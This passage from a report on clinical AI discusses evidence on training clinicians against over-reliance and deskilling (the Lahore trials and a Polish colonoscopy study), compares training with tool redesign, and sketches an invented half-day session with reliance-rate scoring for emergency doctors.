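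Evidence from everyday work is just as hard to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at a Romanian hospital. Nurses already trained in the rules for using AI were more likely to follow the correct procedure, but the link weakened after the researchers adjusted for how well nurses knew the law. If the training works by teaching nurses the law, that adjustment would hide some of its benefit. But the link could also arise because conscientious nurses are more likely to sign up for training.

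It is unclear whether any trial has tested training in how to talk to patients about AI. The Lahore and Munich studies measured diagnosis, so they don't show whether training makes doctors better at explaining an override or dealing with a chatbot's answer.

### Training clinicians or changing the tool

The third Lahore trial suggests that changing the tool can help even clinicians who have already had training. An on-screen warning reaches everyone each time they use the tool, including locums who missed the course. Training 1,000 clinicians for 20 hours each would take 20,000 hours of staff time, or about 12 years of one person's full-time work.

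Software can also enforce habits that people forget. For example, it can make clinicians form a view before looking at the AI's output by hiding that output until they have entered a diagnosis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians did not follow the steps even while researchers were recording them. *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier version of that paper, reports that six physicians, all among the 43 who were supposed to answer first, departed from the instructions in at least one case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers.

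Making checks quick also helps. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than accepting it blindly. For instance, a sepsis alert that showed the anaesthetic chart beside the score would let a doctor spot the steroid in seconds.

Redesign also has risks. Clinicians may come to trust a green light as uncritically as they trusted the original advice, and they will learn to ignore a tool that shows red too often. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends giving pathologists a measure of confidence, but says that only a long study could show how this affects trainees.

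A hospital cannot redesign the chatbot on a patient's phone, and redesigning a display cannot replace a doctor's explanation of an override to a frightened patient. For a hospital's own tools, it probably makes sense to fix the display and workflow first, since these affect every decision. Training can then focus on what only people can do, such as finding the fact that would settle a disagreement and explaining it to the patient. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, because the trials so far have not compared training with redesign.

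### Keeping the ability to work without AI

Training also has to protect skills that clinicians already have. The main evidence that AI can weaken them is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), mentioned in the previous section. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible polyps. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without the software.

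If using AI caused the whole drop in adenoma detection, from 28.4% of patients to 22.4%, these doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 when working without it. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the drop cannot be explained by beginners who had never learned the skill.

But the study had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months. The Polish centres were also busier after the software arrived, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the highlights and searched less actively without them. If so, their performance might recover quickly once they worked unaided, but the study did not follow them long enough to tell.

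A hospital can take precautions before the evidence is certain. Clinicians need unaided skill to work when the software fails, and also to override it when it is running, as the radiologist in the opening case did. A department could schedule regular sessions without AI and track how many abnormalities each clinician finds. Trainees probably need more of these sessions than their seniors, because they may never develop a skill if the software has always done the task for them.

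### A half-day session and its assessment

The session below is invented and untested. It is for 12 emergency doctors whose hospital uses the blood-clot tool from the earlier worked example.

| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Teaching: what data the tool reads, how often it is right at this hospital, and which patients it misjudges |
| 9:40 | Practice: six cases, with the answer and a discussion after each |
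| 10:15 | Break |
| 10:30 | Six doctors take the case test while the other six each hold an observed patient conversation |
| 11:40 | The groups swap |
| 12:50 | Individual feedback |
| 13:00 | End |

The test has 24 short cases. For each one, the doctor decides whether to order a scan, sees the tool's output and then decides again. The output is wrong in eight cases, but she does not know how many are wrong. Seventy minutes should be enough, since physicians in the sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per complex case.

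The examiner scores both kinds of reliance, using the two rates from the first section. One doctor's results might look like this:

| Tool's output | Her first answers | After seeing the output | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 16 cases | 10 right, 6 wrong | Switched to the tool's answer in 3 of the 6 | Relative AI reliance: 50% |
| Wrong in 8 cases | 5 right, 3 wrong | Kept her own answer in 4 of the 5 | Relative self-reliance: 80% |

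The clinician improves from 15 right answers to 17 with the tool, one more than she would have got by copying it. With perfect judgement about when to switch, she would have reached 21. She resists bad advice well but rejects half of the good advice that could have corrected her, so she needs practice at recognising when the tool's answer is better supported than hers, and another warning about AI's mistakes would not help. Her rates for following good advice and resisting bad advice rest on only six and five cases respectively, so a single different decision would move them by 17 or 20 percentage points. They are useful for feedback but too imprecise to decide a pass or fail.

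For the conversation, an actor plays a breathless woman whom the tool has cleared. She has also asked a chatbot, which told her that she could probably go home. The doctor wants a scan because the woman had a clot two years ago, information the tool did not have. An observer notes whether the doctor recommends the scan clearly, admits that the tool had cleared her and gives the earlier clot as the reason for the scan. The observer also checks whether the doctor asks what the woman told the chatbot and what worries her about having the scan.

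Four months later, when the doctors have had time to forget some of the teaching and slip back into old habits, they take a second test with new cases. Six extra cases come without AI output, to check how well the doctors decide alone. Each doctor also has another observed conversation, with a different patient.

The department can use the delay to find out whether the session works. If it has 60 emergency doctors, it could pick 30 at random to attend in March, in groups small enough for the timetable, while the other 30 wait. All 60 would take the second test in July, and those who waited would then attend the session. Comparing the two groups in July would show the effect of the training itself, which the Lahore trials could not. With groups of this size, the department could probably detect a change of 15 to 20 percentage points in either rate, but not a change of five points.

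The department should look at the two rates together. If the trained doctors keep more of their own correct answers but also reject more of the tool's correct answers, the session has mainly made them suspicious of the tool. The department should then add more practice cases in which the tool is right and the doctor's first answer is likely to be wrong.
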